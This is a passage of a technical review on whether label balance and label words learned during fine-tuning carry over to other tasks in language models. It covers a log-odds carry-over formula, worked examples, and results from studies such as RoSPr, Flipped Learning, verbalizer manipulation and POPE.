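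An explicit instruction in the training prompts can more completely prevent a learned behaviour from carrying over to other tasks. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. On unrelated chat prompts, the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, fairly close to the even split in training. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each Spanish training item and left the French items unchanged, the model answered chat prompts in French and never in Spanish.

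That instruction described the habit. Another of their experiments trained models to write insecure code. Instructions that described the bad behavior kept it from spreading, while a similarly worded instruction without that description did not. An ordinary task instruction does not mention that the answer is usually "No", so it may confine a label prior less well. But "Problem" and "Result" do not describe a habit either, and they worked for two of three models.

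A behavior tied to one instruction can also appear under similar instructions. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models to tie bad behavior to an instruction containing a special made-up word. Prompts that resembled the instruction brought back some of the behavior, and sometimes a version with the opposite meaning did too. If a label prior behaved the same way, a target prompt that ended with the same "Answer Yes or No" as the source could bring back the leaning towards "No" on the new task.

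The shift also depends on the mix of source tasks. Suppose a model trains on two equally large yes/no tasks, one with 80% "No" answers and one with 80% "Yes". The pushes towards "No" and "Yes" cancel out for the features the tasks share, so the model can fit both balances only by using the features that distinguish them. A collection of hundreds of tasks should therefore produce a general shift towards "No" only if its yes/no tasks lean that way overall. Minder and colleagues found strong constant shifts after narrow training but little or no trace of them after broad chat tuning. This suggests that results from models tuned on one task may overstate the effect in models tuned on many.

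### A formula for carry-over

Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of an answer into two parts. One is the evidence in the input, and the other is how common each answer was to begin with:

log-odds of "Yes" = evidence + log(share of "Yes" ÷ share of "No")

The evidence is a *log-likelihood ratio*: the logarithm of how much more likely this input would be if the answer were "Yes" than if it were "No". As *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains, the output of a model trained perfectly with cross-entropy contains both parts. On a task with balanced labels, the second part should be zero, so the correct adjustment is to subtract it. Carry-over means that some of it remains:

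target log-odds of "Yes" = evidence + k × log(source share of "Yes" ÷ source share of "No")

Here k ranges from 0, where nothing carries over, to 1, where the model treats the target task as if its labels had the same balance as the source's. If 80% of the source labels are "No", the second term is −1.39 × k.

In the simplest case, training changes only the output layer, all the source items have nearly the same representation, and the target representations have the same length as the source's. Then k is the cosine similarity between the source and target representations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A similarity of 0.5 would carry over half of the source's log prior odds.

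Real models are more complicated than this, and k is a way to think about carry-over, not a measured quantity. It combines the similarity of the prompts, the overlap between label words, and how much of the bias later training has undone. Even on the source task, the model's actual prior may differ from the label frequencies. For this reason, *Prior2Posterior* (2024), which studies classifiers trained on very uneven classes, argues for estimating the prior from a model's own predictions. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the Bayesian correction for label balance also assumes that the inputs within each class look the same in training and testing. That is false when the two tasks differ, so the evidence in the formula has to be the model's estimate of the target evidence.

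The assumption that a fixed shift and the evidence add up has some experimental support. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B yes/no questions about whether it would say various statements. They varied the evidence by putting up to 128 example answers in the prompt, and the shift by adding a fixed vector to the model's representation. A model in which the two effects add in log-odds predicted held-out answers with an average correlation of 0.98. However, the vector pushed Llama towards a personality, such as a psychopathic one, and "Yes" was the matching answer only half the time, so the experiment supports the addition but not a shift towards one word.

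A model's total label prior can also include leanings unrelated to a source task. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, a model without instruction tuning, random words instead of a real input and asked it to choose between "neutral" and "hate". It had no preference when given random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 95% when the words came from a dataset of tweets. That is a shift of 2.94 in log-odds, about twice the largest shift the formula allows for a source task where 80% of the answers are "No". A prior this sensitive to vocabulary could easily hide a smaller one carried over from training.

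### A worked example

We can see how the shift changes answers by using the balanced paraphrase task again as the target. The model gets a signal from each pair, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +d/2 for true paraphrases and −d/2 for other pairs. The *separation* d measures how well the model can tell the two kinds of pair apart. The evidence, which is the log-likelihood ratio, is then d times the signal, so it is also normally distributed.

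The model answers "Yes" if its log-odds are above zero, which means that

d × signal − 1.39 × k > 0, or signal > 1.39 × k ÷ d

On a hard task with d = 1, the cut-off without carry-over is 0. The signal for a true paraphrase is centred on 0.5 and lands above the cut-off 69% of the time. By symmetry, the model also gets 69% of the pairs that aren't paraphrases right, so its accuracy is 69%.

With full carry-over (k = 1), the cut-off moves to 1.39. The cut-off is then 0.89 standard deviations above the centre for true paraphrases, so only 19% of them get the answer "Yes" and 81% get "No". It is 1.89 standard deviations above the centre for the other pairs, so 97% of them get "No". The model therefore answers "No" to (81% + 97%) ÷ 2 = 89% of all pairs, and its accuracy is (19% + 97%) ÷ 2 = 58%. The same steps give the other rows.

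| Separation d | k | Cut-off | Correct on "Yes" pairs | Correct on "No" pairs | "No" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 69% | 69% | 50% | 69% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 42% | 88% | 73% | 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.39 | 19% | 97% | 89% | 58% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 93% | 50% | 93% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.46 | 85% | 98% | 56% | 91% |

When half of the bias carries over, accuracy on the hard task falls by only 4 points, but the model misses more than half of the true paraphrases. On the easier task, accuracy falls by about 2 points even when all of the bias carries over.

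The example assumes that the model weighs the evidence correctly. If a model treated every piece of evidence as twice as strong as it is, the shift would be half as large relative to the evidence, and the model would answer the k = 1 rows as if k were 0.5. Two models could therefore carry over the same prior but differ in how often they answer "No".

### Four predictions

If the formula is roughly right, the default answer on the target should match the majority label of the source. With 80% "Yes" in the source, the shift becomes +1.39, and the model in the example would answer "Yes" to 89% of the hard pairs. A balanced source should produce no shift. This dependence on the source balance is the most useful prediction for identifying a cause, because a leaning that comes from pretraining or from the label words would remain if an experimenter reversed the balance. If two copies of a model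 were trained on opposite 80% skews, their target log-odds should differ by 2.77 × k.

The effect should also be strongest where the evidence is weak. Full carry-over changes an answer only if the evidence for "Yes" lies between 0 and 1.39, meaning the input is between one and four times as likely under "Yes" as under "No". This is true of 39% of the pairs at d = 1 but only 6% at d = 3. Huang's results on moral dilemmas fit this pattern. But a label prior of any origin would produce the same pattern, so it is weak evidence for carry-over in particular.

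Changing the label words should shrink the shift. If the paraphrase task used "Duplicates" and "Not duplicates", the direct route through the lists for "Yes" and "No" would mostly disappear. Some influence could still pass through the earlier layers, particularly since one of the new labels is also negative. If the shift stayed just as large, that would suggest the model had learned to favour a negative verdict rather than the word "No".

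The shift should help if the target task has the same skew as the source. If 80% of the correct answers in both tasks are "No", full carry-over (k = 1) raises accuracy on the hard task from 69% to 81%, although always answering "No" would score 80%. If 80% of the target's correct answers are "Yes" instead, accuracy would fall to 34%. The size of the skew also matters. On a target with about 63% "No", like the WSC validation set, k = 0.5 would raise accuracy from 69% to 72%, but k = 1 would lower it to 68% because the full shift is too large for that balance.

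## Do shared answer words matter more than similar task content?

A source task and a target task can share label words, such as "Yes" and "No", or need the same skill. The formula in the previous section suggests that label words matter a great deal, because a model uses the same numbers for "Yes" and "No" in every task. Experiments on T0 and similar models mostly support this. Training on one task helped another more when the answers took the same form, even when the tasks had little else in common. There is also good evidence that similar content matters, particularly in models without instruction tuning. But nearly all of this work measured accuracy, and none of it varied the label balance of a source task, so it is only indirect evidence about how label bias carries over.

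### Same data, different answer format

In 2022, Ye and colleagues built RoSPr (Retrieval of Soft Prompt), a method for improving T0-3B on new tasks without changing the model's weights. A *soft prompt* is a short list of vectors placed before the input's word vectors. Training adjusts these vectors directly, so they need not correspond to real words. They trained a separate soft prompt, 100 vectors long, for each of 230 written prompts from T0's training data. They left out WikiQA, among other datasets, because its labels are unbalanced, although T0 itself had already trained on it.

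For a new task, one method took 32 of its items, looked up the most similar training items, and used the soft prompt that came up most often among them. This raised average accuracy on 11 datasets from 51.22% to 53.24%. On RTE, an entailment dataset, accuracy rose from 64.55% to 71.54%.

They then examined what makes a soft prompt useful on the targets RTE, COPA (choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event) and WiC (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). For each target, they picked the source dataset that most often supplied the best soft prompt and compared two soft prompts trained on it. One came from a written prompt with the same answer format as the target, and the other from a written prompt with a different format. The soft prompt with the matching format did better on all three.

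Both soft prompts were trained on the same dataset, with the same frozen model and training settings, so a difference in subject matter or skill cannot explain the result. But the written prompts come from a library of hand-made templates, and two templates can differ in more than their answer options, so the result may not be due to format alone.

"Answer format" also covers more than label words. In COPA, the options are two statements that change with every item, so a source task with the same format cannot share fixed answer words with it. RTE and WiC are more informative about shared words because both take "yes" or "no".

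Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison for RTE and WiC, with paraphrase, sentiment and multiple-choice questions as source tasks. Yes/no soft prompts beat the others in every case. Among the yes/no soft prompts, those from sentiment did best on both targets. This is surprising, since paraphrase tasks involve comparing two texts, much as RTE and WiC do, while sentiment tasks involve judging the tone of one. Ye and colleagues conclude that sharing an answer format matters more than requiring similar knowledge.

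The experiment measured accuracy, though, and a soft prompt can raise accuracy by helping the model use the input or by cancelling a label bias that T0 already had. The source tasks may also have differed in label balance. If "No" was more common in the paraphrase data than in the sentiment data, the paraphrase soft prompt could have scored lower because it carried over more bias, even if its content was more useful.

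Ye and colleagues nearly measured a label prior. In one version of RoSPr, they gave the model each soft prompt with the target instruction but no input, and preferred soft prompts that left the possible answers about equally likely. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 53.24% to 53.38%. They did not report which answers the soft prompts favoured.

One soft prompt came from an answer-verification prompt for Social IQa, named "Check if a random answer is valid or not". Social IQa has three options per question, so about two in three random answers should be wrong. In one run, RoSPr chose this soft prompt for three of the ten wordings of WSC, where always answering "No" scores about 63%. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points on one wording and fell by 1.9 and 4.8 points on the other two. A bias towards "No" carried over from Social IQa would do little harm on WSC, where nearly the same share of answers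 is "No", so these scores cannot show whether there was one.

### When the target needs a new word

Largely the same team tested label words more directly in *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which compared ordinary instruction tuning with a method that reverses what the model has to predict.

Ordinarily, the model gets an instruction and an input, and computes the probability of each answer. In Flipped Learning, it gets the input and a possible answer, and computes the probability of the instruction. In one example, the model gets the sentences "The girl was found in Drummondville" and "Drummondville contains the girl" with the answer "Yes", and has to fill in the missing words that turn this into an entailment question. To classify a new item, the model tries each possible answer and picks the one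 that makes the instruction most probable.

Bayes' rule connects the two directions. For a given instruction and input,

P(answer | instruction, input) is proportional to P(instruction | input, answer) × P(answer | input)

Flipped Learning assumes that the last factor is the same for every answer and leaves it out. The model therefore never has to produce a label word, so a simple preference for producing "No" can't directly affect the result. A bias could still arise if one answer made the instruction more probable regardless of the input.

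Training raises the probability of the instruction when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong. When training only raised the probability for right answers, the model predicted the instruction equally well from right and wrong answers.

Ye, Kim and colleagues trained their Flipped models on 20 of T0's datasets. For comparison, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Direct, on the same datasets for the same number of steps, but with the ordinary objective. The match is imperfect because Flipped also used a lower learning rate and started from a different version of the T5 language model. They used different versions because each method had worked badly from the other's starting point.

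The most revealing targets were CB and the three rounds of ANLI, entailment datasets with a third possible answer, such as "maybe", for cases where the first sentence does not establish whether the second is true. Unlike "yes" and "no", "maybe" had not been a label word in training. Ye and colleagues report that T0 and Direct were heavily biased towards "yes" and "no", while Flipped spread its answers more evenly.

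They scored the models with macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of items given that label that belong to the class. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores across classes, so a model that never uses one of the answers scores badly.

| Dataset | T0 3B | Direct 3B | Flipped 3B | T0 11B | Flipped 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 30.94 | 49.81 | 52.27 | 53.82 | 61.51 |
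| ANLI, round 1 | 24.39 | 30.17 | 33.92 | 34.72 | 34.93 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 23.73 | 28.23 | 32.62 | 31.25 | 32.59 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 23.45 | 30.41 | 34.65 | 33.84 | 34.77 |

ANLI's three classes are almost equally common, so guessing among all three answers scores about 33. Guessing only between "yes" and "no" scores about 27, and always giving the same answer scores about 17. The smaller T0 scores below 27, and the smaller Flipped model scores close to 33. The smaller Flipped model therefore gained mainly by spreading its answers, and its scores show little skill at the task. On CB, Direct also did far better than the smaller T0, so most of Flipped's improvement there came from the new training settings, not the reversed objective.

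The larger T0 had more skill, but its scores suggest that it rarely used the third answer, "maybe". If a model never answers "maybe" and does equally well on the other two classes, its macro-F1 is 0.8 times its accuracy. The RoSPr paper gives the larger T0's accuracy on the three rounds as 43.56%, 38.68% and 41.26%, so this pattern would produce macro-F1 scores of 34.8, 30.9 and 33.0. The actual scores are within a point of these. This is only a rough check, because the scores are averages over many wordings of the question, some of which use other label words.

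Instruction tuning may not be the only reason models neglect an answer in three-way entailment. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was not instruction-tuned, scored 29.72 on CB and between 20.90 and 23.77 on ANLI, although Ye and colleagues tested it with only one wording per dataset.

### Twenty ways to say yes and no

In a second test, Ye and colleagues kept the tasks the same and replaced the label words. They used 20 pairs, including "yes" and "no", "true" and "false", "agree" and "disagree", and "yep" and "nope". CB also needed a third word for each pair, such as "neither" or "iffy". The table shows the 3-billion-parameter Flipped model's average lead, in F1 points, across all the label words.

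| Compared with | RTE | CB | WSC | IMDB (in training) | PAWS (in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 3B | 23.37 | 18.78 | 10.92 | 25.55 | 46.68 |
| Direct 3B | 16.42 | 13.46 | 7.82 | 20.74 | 34.66 |
| T0 11B | 19.72 | 12.32 | 10.81 | 26.63 | 31.91 |

The paper lists the third dataset as WSC in the results but as WiC in the set-up description and the appendix.

With the ordinary label words, the larger T0 instead outscored the smaller Flipped model on RTE, 80.91 to 71.03. Ye and colleagues note that the ordinary models still had the highest individual scores, mostly with label words that appeared in their training data.

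The strongest evidence comes from PAWS, a paraphrase dataset that all of these models had trained on. The ordinary models fell furthest behind on this test, although skill should have carried over best to the same task if similar content were enough. Much of what they had learned about paraphrase therefore seems to have depended on particular label words.

Some of the gap may come from the choice of words. "Yep" and "nope" are good substitutes for "yes" and "no", but "fine" and "disagreeable" are odd answers to a question about whether two sentences mean the same thing. Direct is the fairest comparison because it had the same training data as Flipped, and Flipped still led it by 8 to 35 points.

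### Familiar words and favoured answers

A preference for "yes" and "no" over "maybe" is different from a preference for "No" over "Yes". A model could learn the first from source tasks with perfectly balanced labels, because "maybe" was never a correct answer. The Flipkart and IMDB example at the start of this article had the same problem. Training that raises the scores of "Yes" and "No" by the same amount leaves the log-odds between them unchanged, whereas carry-over of label balance would have to change the log-odds.

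Testing this requires a target task where both label words are familiar. WiC qualifies, and its two classes are equally common. The smaller T0 had an accuracy of 50.69% on WiC in the RoSPr paper and a macro-F1 of 38.53 in the Flipped Learning paper. Random guessing would score about 50 on both measures, while always giving the same answer would score 50% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 33. If T0 behaved the same way with every wording of the question, the two scores imply that it gave one of the two answers about 94% of the time.

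This is a strong preference for one of two familiar answer words, although the scores do not show which one. Direct had a macro-F1 of 36.42 and the two Flipped models had 37.36 and 39.26, so reversing the objective did not remove the problem. Training on WikiQA cannot fully explain the preference either, because WikiQA was not among the 20 datasets used to train Direct and Flipped. The larger T0 chose between the two words much more evenly, with a macro-F1 of 51.64.

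The Flipped Learning results are therefore good evidence that ordinary instruction tuning ties a model's skill to familiar label words, but weak evidence about a leaning towards "No". Ye and colleagues also tried calibrating the smaller T0, and its scores got worse.

More recent models can also have a bias tied to a word. Huang found one tied to "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not trace it to a source task.

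### How much a model learns from the list of answers

Instruction tuning may tie a model's skill to particular label words because learning the allowed answers is the quickest way to improve. Kung and Peng used Super-NaturalInstructions to train a version of T5 with 770 million parameters. Their models did nearly as well with only a list of labels as with full task definitions. They also measured how much of the improvement came from learning that list.

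Before training, only 27% of the model's answers to classification tasks were allowed labels, and 12.78% were correct. After training on one item per task, about 97% were allowed labels and 43% were correct, close to the 42.65% that Kung and Peng calculated for picking an allowed label at random. With 200 items per task, 52% were correct. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning which answers were possible.

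This fits well with the idea of a default answer. A model that had learned only to answer "No" whenever it was an option would do as well as random guessing on yes/no tasks with balanced labels.

The same pattern held for a larger model, LLaMA 7B, which classified 59.19% of items correctly after training with full definitions and 56.61% after training with only the labels. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already tuned on general instructions, depended more on the definitions when writing free text than when classifying. Without further training, reducing the definition to the labels lowered its classification accuracy from 45.08% to 41.66% and its score on free-text tasks from 44.40 to 34.80.

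These results show that the list of answers provides most of the benefit that a task definition would. They do not show that the content of a task is irrelevant, because the inputs were unchanged and the prompts still included worked examples, so a model could work out the task without a definition.

A shared format may help partly because the model produces valid answers more often. On the same test tasks, only 64.61% of T0's answers were allowed labels, and its accuracy was 34.03%. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the allowed labels, its accuracy rose to 51.31%. But more frequent valid answers cannot explain the results of RoSPr or Flipped Learning, because those experiments compared only the allowed answers with each other.

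### Changing what the words mean

If skill is tied to label words, a model should struggle when an instruction gives those words a new meaning. Li, Yan and colleagues tested this on nine two-class datasets in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023). A *verbalizer* assigns a word to each class. For film reviews, a natural verbalizer uses "positive" for a positive review, a neutral one uses an unrelated word such as "lake", and a flipped one uses "negative". Each instruction specified which word to use for each class. The researchers tested 100 items for each dataset and verbalizer, and gave the models no worked examples.

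Smaller models did worse with neutral words than with natural ones. The gap almost disappeared in the strongest models of the time (text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4). Flipped words were harder. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which were both trained on large collections of instruction tasks, scored well below 50% with them. Across all the flipped verbalizers, ChatGPT scored 11.8 points lower than with natural words, and GPT-4 15.7 points lower.

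For the largest model in each family, swapping "1" and "0" hurt performance the least, swapping "yes" and "no" hurt it more, and swapping the dataset's own label names hurt it the most. With the label names swapped, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were right only about half the time on average.

The results behind this average varied widely between tasks. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, ChatGPT gained 1 point when the label names were swapped, and GPT-4 lost 5. On SICK, an entailment dataset, they lost 96 and 99 points, which left their accuracy near zero. A model that always gave the same answer would score well above zero on a test with many items from both classes, because it would be right about every item in one class. To get almost every item wrong, the models must have judged the sentences correctly and then used the label names in their usual sense.

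Li and colleagues suggest that an unusual rule is harder to follow on entailment than on sentiment because entailment needs more reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did help a great deal on entailment. If they are right, the content of a task affects how strongly a model keeps to the usual meaning of its label words.

But the answer words changed along with the task. The sentiment test swapped "positive" and "negative", while the SICK test swapped "entailment" and "contradiction", and one pair may be easier to reverse than the other. Results also differed between the two paraphrase datasets, so a broad category such as "paraphrase" does not predict the effect. Both models handled swapped labels on QQP, but on MRPC ChatGPT did much worse and GPT-4 did not.

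Li and colleagues used each neutral word pair in both directions, for instance "lake" for positive reviews and "river" for negative ones, and then the reverse. This would be a good way to separate a preference for a word from a preference for a class, but they combined the results into averages, which cannot show either preference.

### The case for similar content

The strongest evidence that similar task content matters comes from *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* by Su, Wang and colleagues (2021). They trained a soft prompt for each of 17 tasks of six types and used it unchanged on the other tasks. Their main models were RoBERTa-large and the largest T5 (11 billion parameters). A soft prompt usually worked well on another task of the same type, but on a task of a different type it often did no better than a prompt made of random numbers.

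The poor transfer between different types of task could have been an effect of label words, because each type had its own. The sentiment tasks used "positive" and "negative", the entailment tasks "yes" and "no", and the paraphrase tasks "true" and "false". Su and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the smaller RoBERTa-base, using the same numbers (1, 2 and so on) as labels for every task. Transfer between different types of task generally did not improve. They conclude that these tasks need different abilities and that different label words were not the main obstacle.

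This seems to contradict RoSPr, where a sentiment soft prompt was the best choice for an entailment task, probably because the models differ. T0 could already follow written instructions and was given one for RTE, so the soft prompt only had to adjust how T0 did the task. RoBERTa had no instruction tuning and was given no written instruction, so the soft prompt had to supply the whole task. A soft prompt trained on film reviews would not get RoBERTa to compare two sentences.

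Shared number labels also connect tasks less strongly than a shared "yes" and "no". "Yes" means something similar in entailment and paraphrase tasks, which models learn in pretraining, whereas "1" has no such meaning. The test with numbers shows that identical labels are not enough for a skill to transfer, but meaningful words might still help.

Su and colleagues also looked for a measure of task similarity that would predict transfer. They gave a model each soft prompt without an input and compared which of its internal units became active. Transfer tended to be better when the active units overlapped more, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for RoBERTa-large and 0.37 for the largest T5. This overlap predicted transfer better than the similarity between the soft prompts' own numbers did. The result fits the earlier argument that transfer depends on how similarly a model represents two tasks,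 rather than on what researchers call them.

Another experiment shows why accuracy needs careful interpretation. Su and colleagues trained a small network on one entailment dataset, MNLI, to convert soft prompts for RoBERTa-large into soft prompts for the largest T5. With the converted prompts, T5 reached 82.7% and 88.2% accuracy on two other entailment datasets but only 36.8% on QQP. About 37% of QQP's question pairs are duplicates, so the model would get roughly this score by answering "true" every time. But a random soft prompt scored 36.4%, so if the model was defaulting to "true", that did not depend on the entailment training.

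The RoSPr study also contains some evidence that similar task content matters. Ye and colleagues checked which of the retrieved soft prompts would have given the highest accuracy on each target task. On RTE, the best prompt came from PAWS, the paraphrase dataset, for all ten wordings of the question. On COPA, it came from multiple-choice question answering for seven of eight wordings.

However, this comparison only included soft prompts that the search had found by looking for similar text, so yes/no soft prompts from sentiment tasks may not have been among the candidates for RTE. When such a prompt was available, it sometimes performed best. For one wording of WiC, the best candidate came from a yes/no question about whether a film reviewer enjoyed the film, and it raised accuracy from 49.84% to 57.99%. On CB, another entailment task, a paraphrase soft prompt was the best choice for only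 one wording. For most of the other wordings, the best soft prompt came from multiple-choice questions or conversation summaries.

### Adding a closer training task

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested the effect of similar task content with full instruction tuning, which makes their experiment closer to ordinary practice. They varied the types of task in the training data and tested the models on two entailment datasets, MNLI and QNLI. MNLI has three possible answers, while QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, has two.

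The first mixture contained only tasks that require free text, such as translation. The second added all other task types except entailment. The third and fourth each added one of the two entailment datasets to the second. The table shows accuracy in percent. The figures for Llama-2 13B are averages of three training runs, and the others come from one run each.

| Training tasks | Llama-2 13B: QNLI | Llama-2 13B: MNLI | Llama-2 7B: QNLI | Llama-2 7B: MNLI | Mistral 7B: QNLI | Mistral 7B: MNLI |
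|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text only | 54.3 | 37.6 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 50.6 | 31.6 |
| All types except entailment | 66.3 | 51.2 | 59.4 | 44.7 | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| The same, plus QNLI | 74.4 | 56.5 | 66.2 | 49.7 | 76.6 | 46.3 |
| The same, plus MNLI | 68.0 | 64.8 | 58.6 | 48.8 | 52.9 | 56.0 |

Adding QNLI improved MNLI by about 5 points in all three models, the clearest sign in the experiment that a related task helps. Adding MNLI had mixed effects on QNLI, improving it by 1.7 points in the largest model but lowering it by 0.8 points in Llama-2 7B and 7.5 in Mistral 7B. Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe a consistent trend in favour of closer tasks, but acknowledge that it is not statistically significant and suggest that two target tasks may be too few.

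In the largest model, moving from the free-text mixture to the second mixture raised accuracy by 12 points on QNLI and 14 on MNLI, although neither mixture contained an entailment task. Adding either entailment dataset afterwards raised accuracy on the other by less. The larger gains could come from practice at choosing from a set of answers, which would suggest that format matters more than content. But the second mixture also contained many tasks that involve careful reading, and it added several types of task at once, whereas each later step added a single dataset.

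Bigoulaeva and colleagues used the usual task categories to define how close two tasks are. Two entailment datasets tend to have similar inputs and instructions as well as similar content, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of content from that of format.

Mistral's QNLI accuracy fell to 52.9%, barely better than chance. Training on MNLI might have left the model with a bias that hurt it on a task with two answers, but the drop could also have a more ordinary explanation in how the outputs were scored. The scoring method matched each output to the closest allowed answer, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that Mistral often added irrelevant text or printed both options with emojis, which made its answers hard to score. Recall for each QNLI answer would help distinguish these explanations, since a carried-over bias should lower recall for one answer and raise it for the other.

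## What happens when the label balance of the source task changes?

If label balance carries over, changing only the balance of a source task should change the answers on a target task. Few researchers have tried this with language models. Krishna and colleagues came closest, in one part of their study of ten datasets. Developers of models that answer questions about images have run similar experiments, because those models often answered "Yes" by default.

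### One source task, two label balances

Krishna and colleagues trained their copies of the base Llama 3.2 3B model with LoRA. They normally drew 10,000 training items and 2,000 test items from each dataset.

The Flipkart product reviews are 81.2% positive, 13.9% negative and 4.9% neutral. The researchers made a second version that raised the negative share from "around 20%" (which seems to include the neutral reviews) to 50%. They trained a copy of the model on each version and compared the two copies on other datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

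| Test dataset | Label balance of the test | Untuned model | Trained on skewed Flipkart | Trained on balanced Flipkart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Two classes, 50% each | 38.45 | 39.10 | 50.05 |
| IMDB film reviews | Two classes, 50% each | 51.45 | 77.15 | 57.80 |
| Amazon reviews | Five ratings, 20% each | 31.80 | 38.70 | 38.80 |
| GSM8K maths problems | No classes | 9.78 | 14.59 | 13.00 |

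The gain on toxicity is weak evidence. A copy that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the balanced copy's 50.05% shows no skill. The untuned model and the skewed copy scored well below 50%, probably because many of their answers were not allowed labels, and the balanced copy may only have given valid answers more often. The paper also reports the skewed copy's score inconsistently, as 39.10% in one table and 49.10% in another. If 49.10% is correct, balancing the reviews made almost no difference.

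The 19-point fall on IMDB is far too large to be chance variation among 2,000 test items. Krishna and colleagues published confusion matrices for both copies, which count the test items for each pairing of correct and predicted label. Both copies leaned towards "negative", the balanced copy more so. If all the answers were valid and all the mistakes were positive reviews labelled "negative", the skewed copy recognised 54% of the positive reviews and the balanced copy only 16%.

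Simple carry-over predicts that a source with 81% positive labels should produce a lean towards "positive" and that a balanced source should produce no lean, so something else must have pushed both copies towards "negative". However, the copy that saw fewer positive labels in training also gave fewer positive answers on IMDB, as carry-over predicts.

Krishna and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a skewed source preserves a useful prior for targets with a similar label distribution, such as IMDB. But they describe IMDB as half positive and half negative, so this explanation cannot be right. IMDB's label distribution is closer to that of the balanced Flipkart reviews, which gave the worse result. The toxicity data is also split evenly, so a match in label balance cannot explain why the two targets moved in opposite directions.

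Their other explanation is review length. Negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer than positive ones, so a model can learn to associate length with negative reviews. On IMDB, length differs little between the classes. If most film reviews are longer than most product reviews, a model using this rule would lean towards labelling both positive and negative film reviews "negative", which fits the errors. The untuned model already tended to label shorter reviews positive, so the rule may not come entirely from Flipkart.

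Length and carry-over can also work together. In log-odds, length would push the skewed copy towards "negative" while the source labels pushed it towards "positive". Balancing the source removes the second push, so the lean towards "negative" grows. But the balanced copy also saw more long negative reviews, and could have learned the length rule more strongly without any label prior carrying over. Trimming the reviews so that both classes had the same lengths would separate these explanations, but Krishna and colleagues did not try this.

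A rough calculation suggests that the change in label balance could explain much of the fall from 77.15% to 57.80%, but not all of it, even if the source's label bias carried over fully to the target. If we ignore the neutral reviews, the skewed source has prior log-odds of log(81.2 ÷ 13.9) = 1.77 in favour of "positive", so removing the skew could shift the target by at most about that much. In the bell-curve model from the earlier worked example, the fall requires a shift of at least 2.2, assuming that both copies are equally good at judging reviews.

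The researchers' label coding may also complicate the results. In their charts, 0 means "negative" for IMDB but "positive" for Flipkart, and one chart mentions a "numeric" version of the balanced copy. If a model learned to output these numbers, a habit of answering "0" would look like a positive bias on one dataset and a negative bias on the other. It is unclear whether this affected the IMDB results.

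Repeated training runs would also help, because the paper reports two quite different sets of results for a copy trained on Amazon reviews. In the main comparison, it scored 39.95% on Flipkart and 69.05% on IMDB. In a later test of deliberately wrong labels, the copy trained on correct labels scored 15.85% and 48.65%, about the same as the copy trained on wrong labels (16.75% and 48.80%). The gap between the two supposedly similar Amazon copies with correct labels is as large as the effect of balancing Flipkart.

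### Large drops without skewed labels

In some of the study's most extreme results, the models seem to be giving a default answer. On Flipkart, the untuned model scored 63.55%, the copy trained on the paraphrase dataset PAWS scored 12.10%, and the copy trained on the entailment dataset MNLI scored 5.85%.

These scores are close to what a model would get by always giving one of the rarer answers. Always answering "negative" would score 13.9%, and always answering "neutral" would score 4.9%. MNLI also has a class called "neutral", so the MNLI copy may have kept using a familiar word. The PAWS copy could have had a similar problem with "negative".

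Accuracy cannot confirm this, because both copies could instead have answered with labels from their own training tasks, which the grading model would have marked wrong. A confusion matrix would distinguish these possibilities, but Krishna and colleagues published matrices for Flipkart only for the copies trained on IMDB and toxicity.

The errors cannot come from skewed source labels, because PAWS and MNLI both have balanced classes. At most, they would show that a model can carry over a label *word*. Training on maths problems, which have no classes, also lowered accuracy on Flipkart, to 46.10%.

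The large gains on Flipkart need the same caution. The copy tuned on toxicity reached 83.90% and the copy tuned on IMDB reached 85.55%, but always answering "positive" would score 81.2%. The untuned model scored less than that, though it could probably recognise a good review, since an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 90.95% with three worked examples in its prompt. Much of the change after training may therefore come from learning what kind of answer to give.

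The Flipkart comparison shows that changing a source task's label balance can greatly change a model's answers on another task. Because each of these copies trained on only one dataset, the comparison doesn't show how often this happens in a model tuned on hundreds of tasks.

### Why models answered "Yes" about images

Vision-language models take an image and a written question. Many early ones described objects that were not in the image, and answered "Yes" when a user asked whether such an object was there. A test called POPE measures this with questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The correct answer is "No" for half of them.

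In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported that LLaVA-13B had an accuracy of 50% on POPE and an F1 score of 0.66 for "Yes", almost exactly what a model gets by answering "Yes" every time. They blamed the training data. None of the instruction data they compared, from five models, included difficult negative instructions, meaning questions or requests that wrongly describe the image. Since all five models lacked such data, the comparison alone cannot show that its absence caused the bias.

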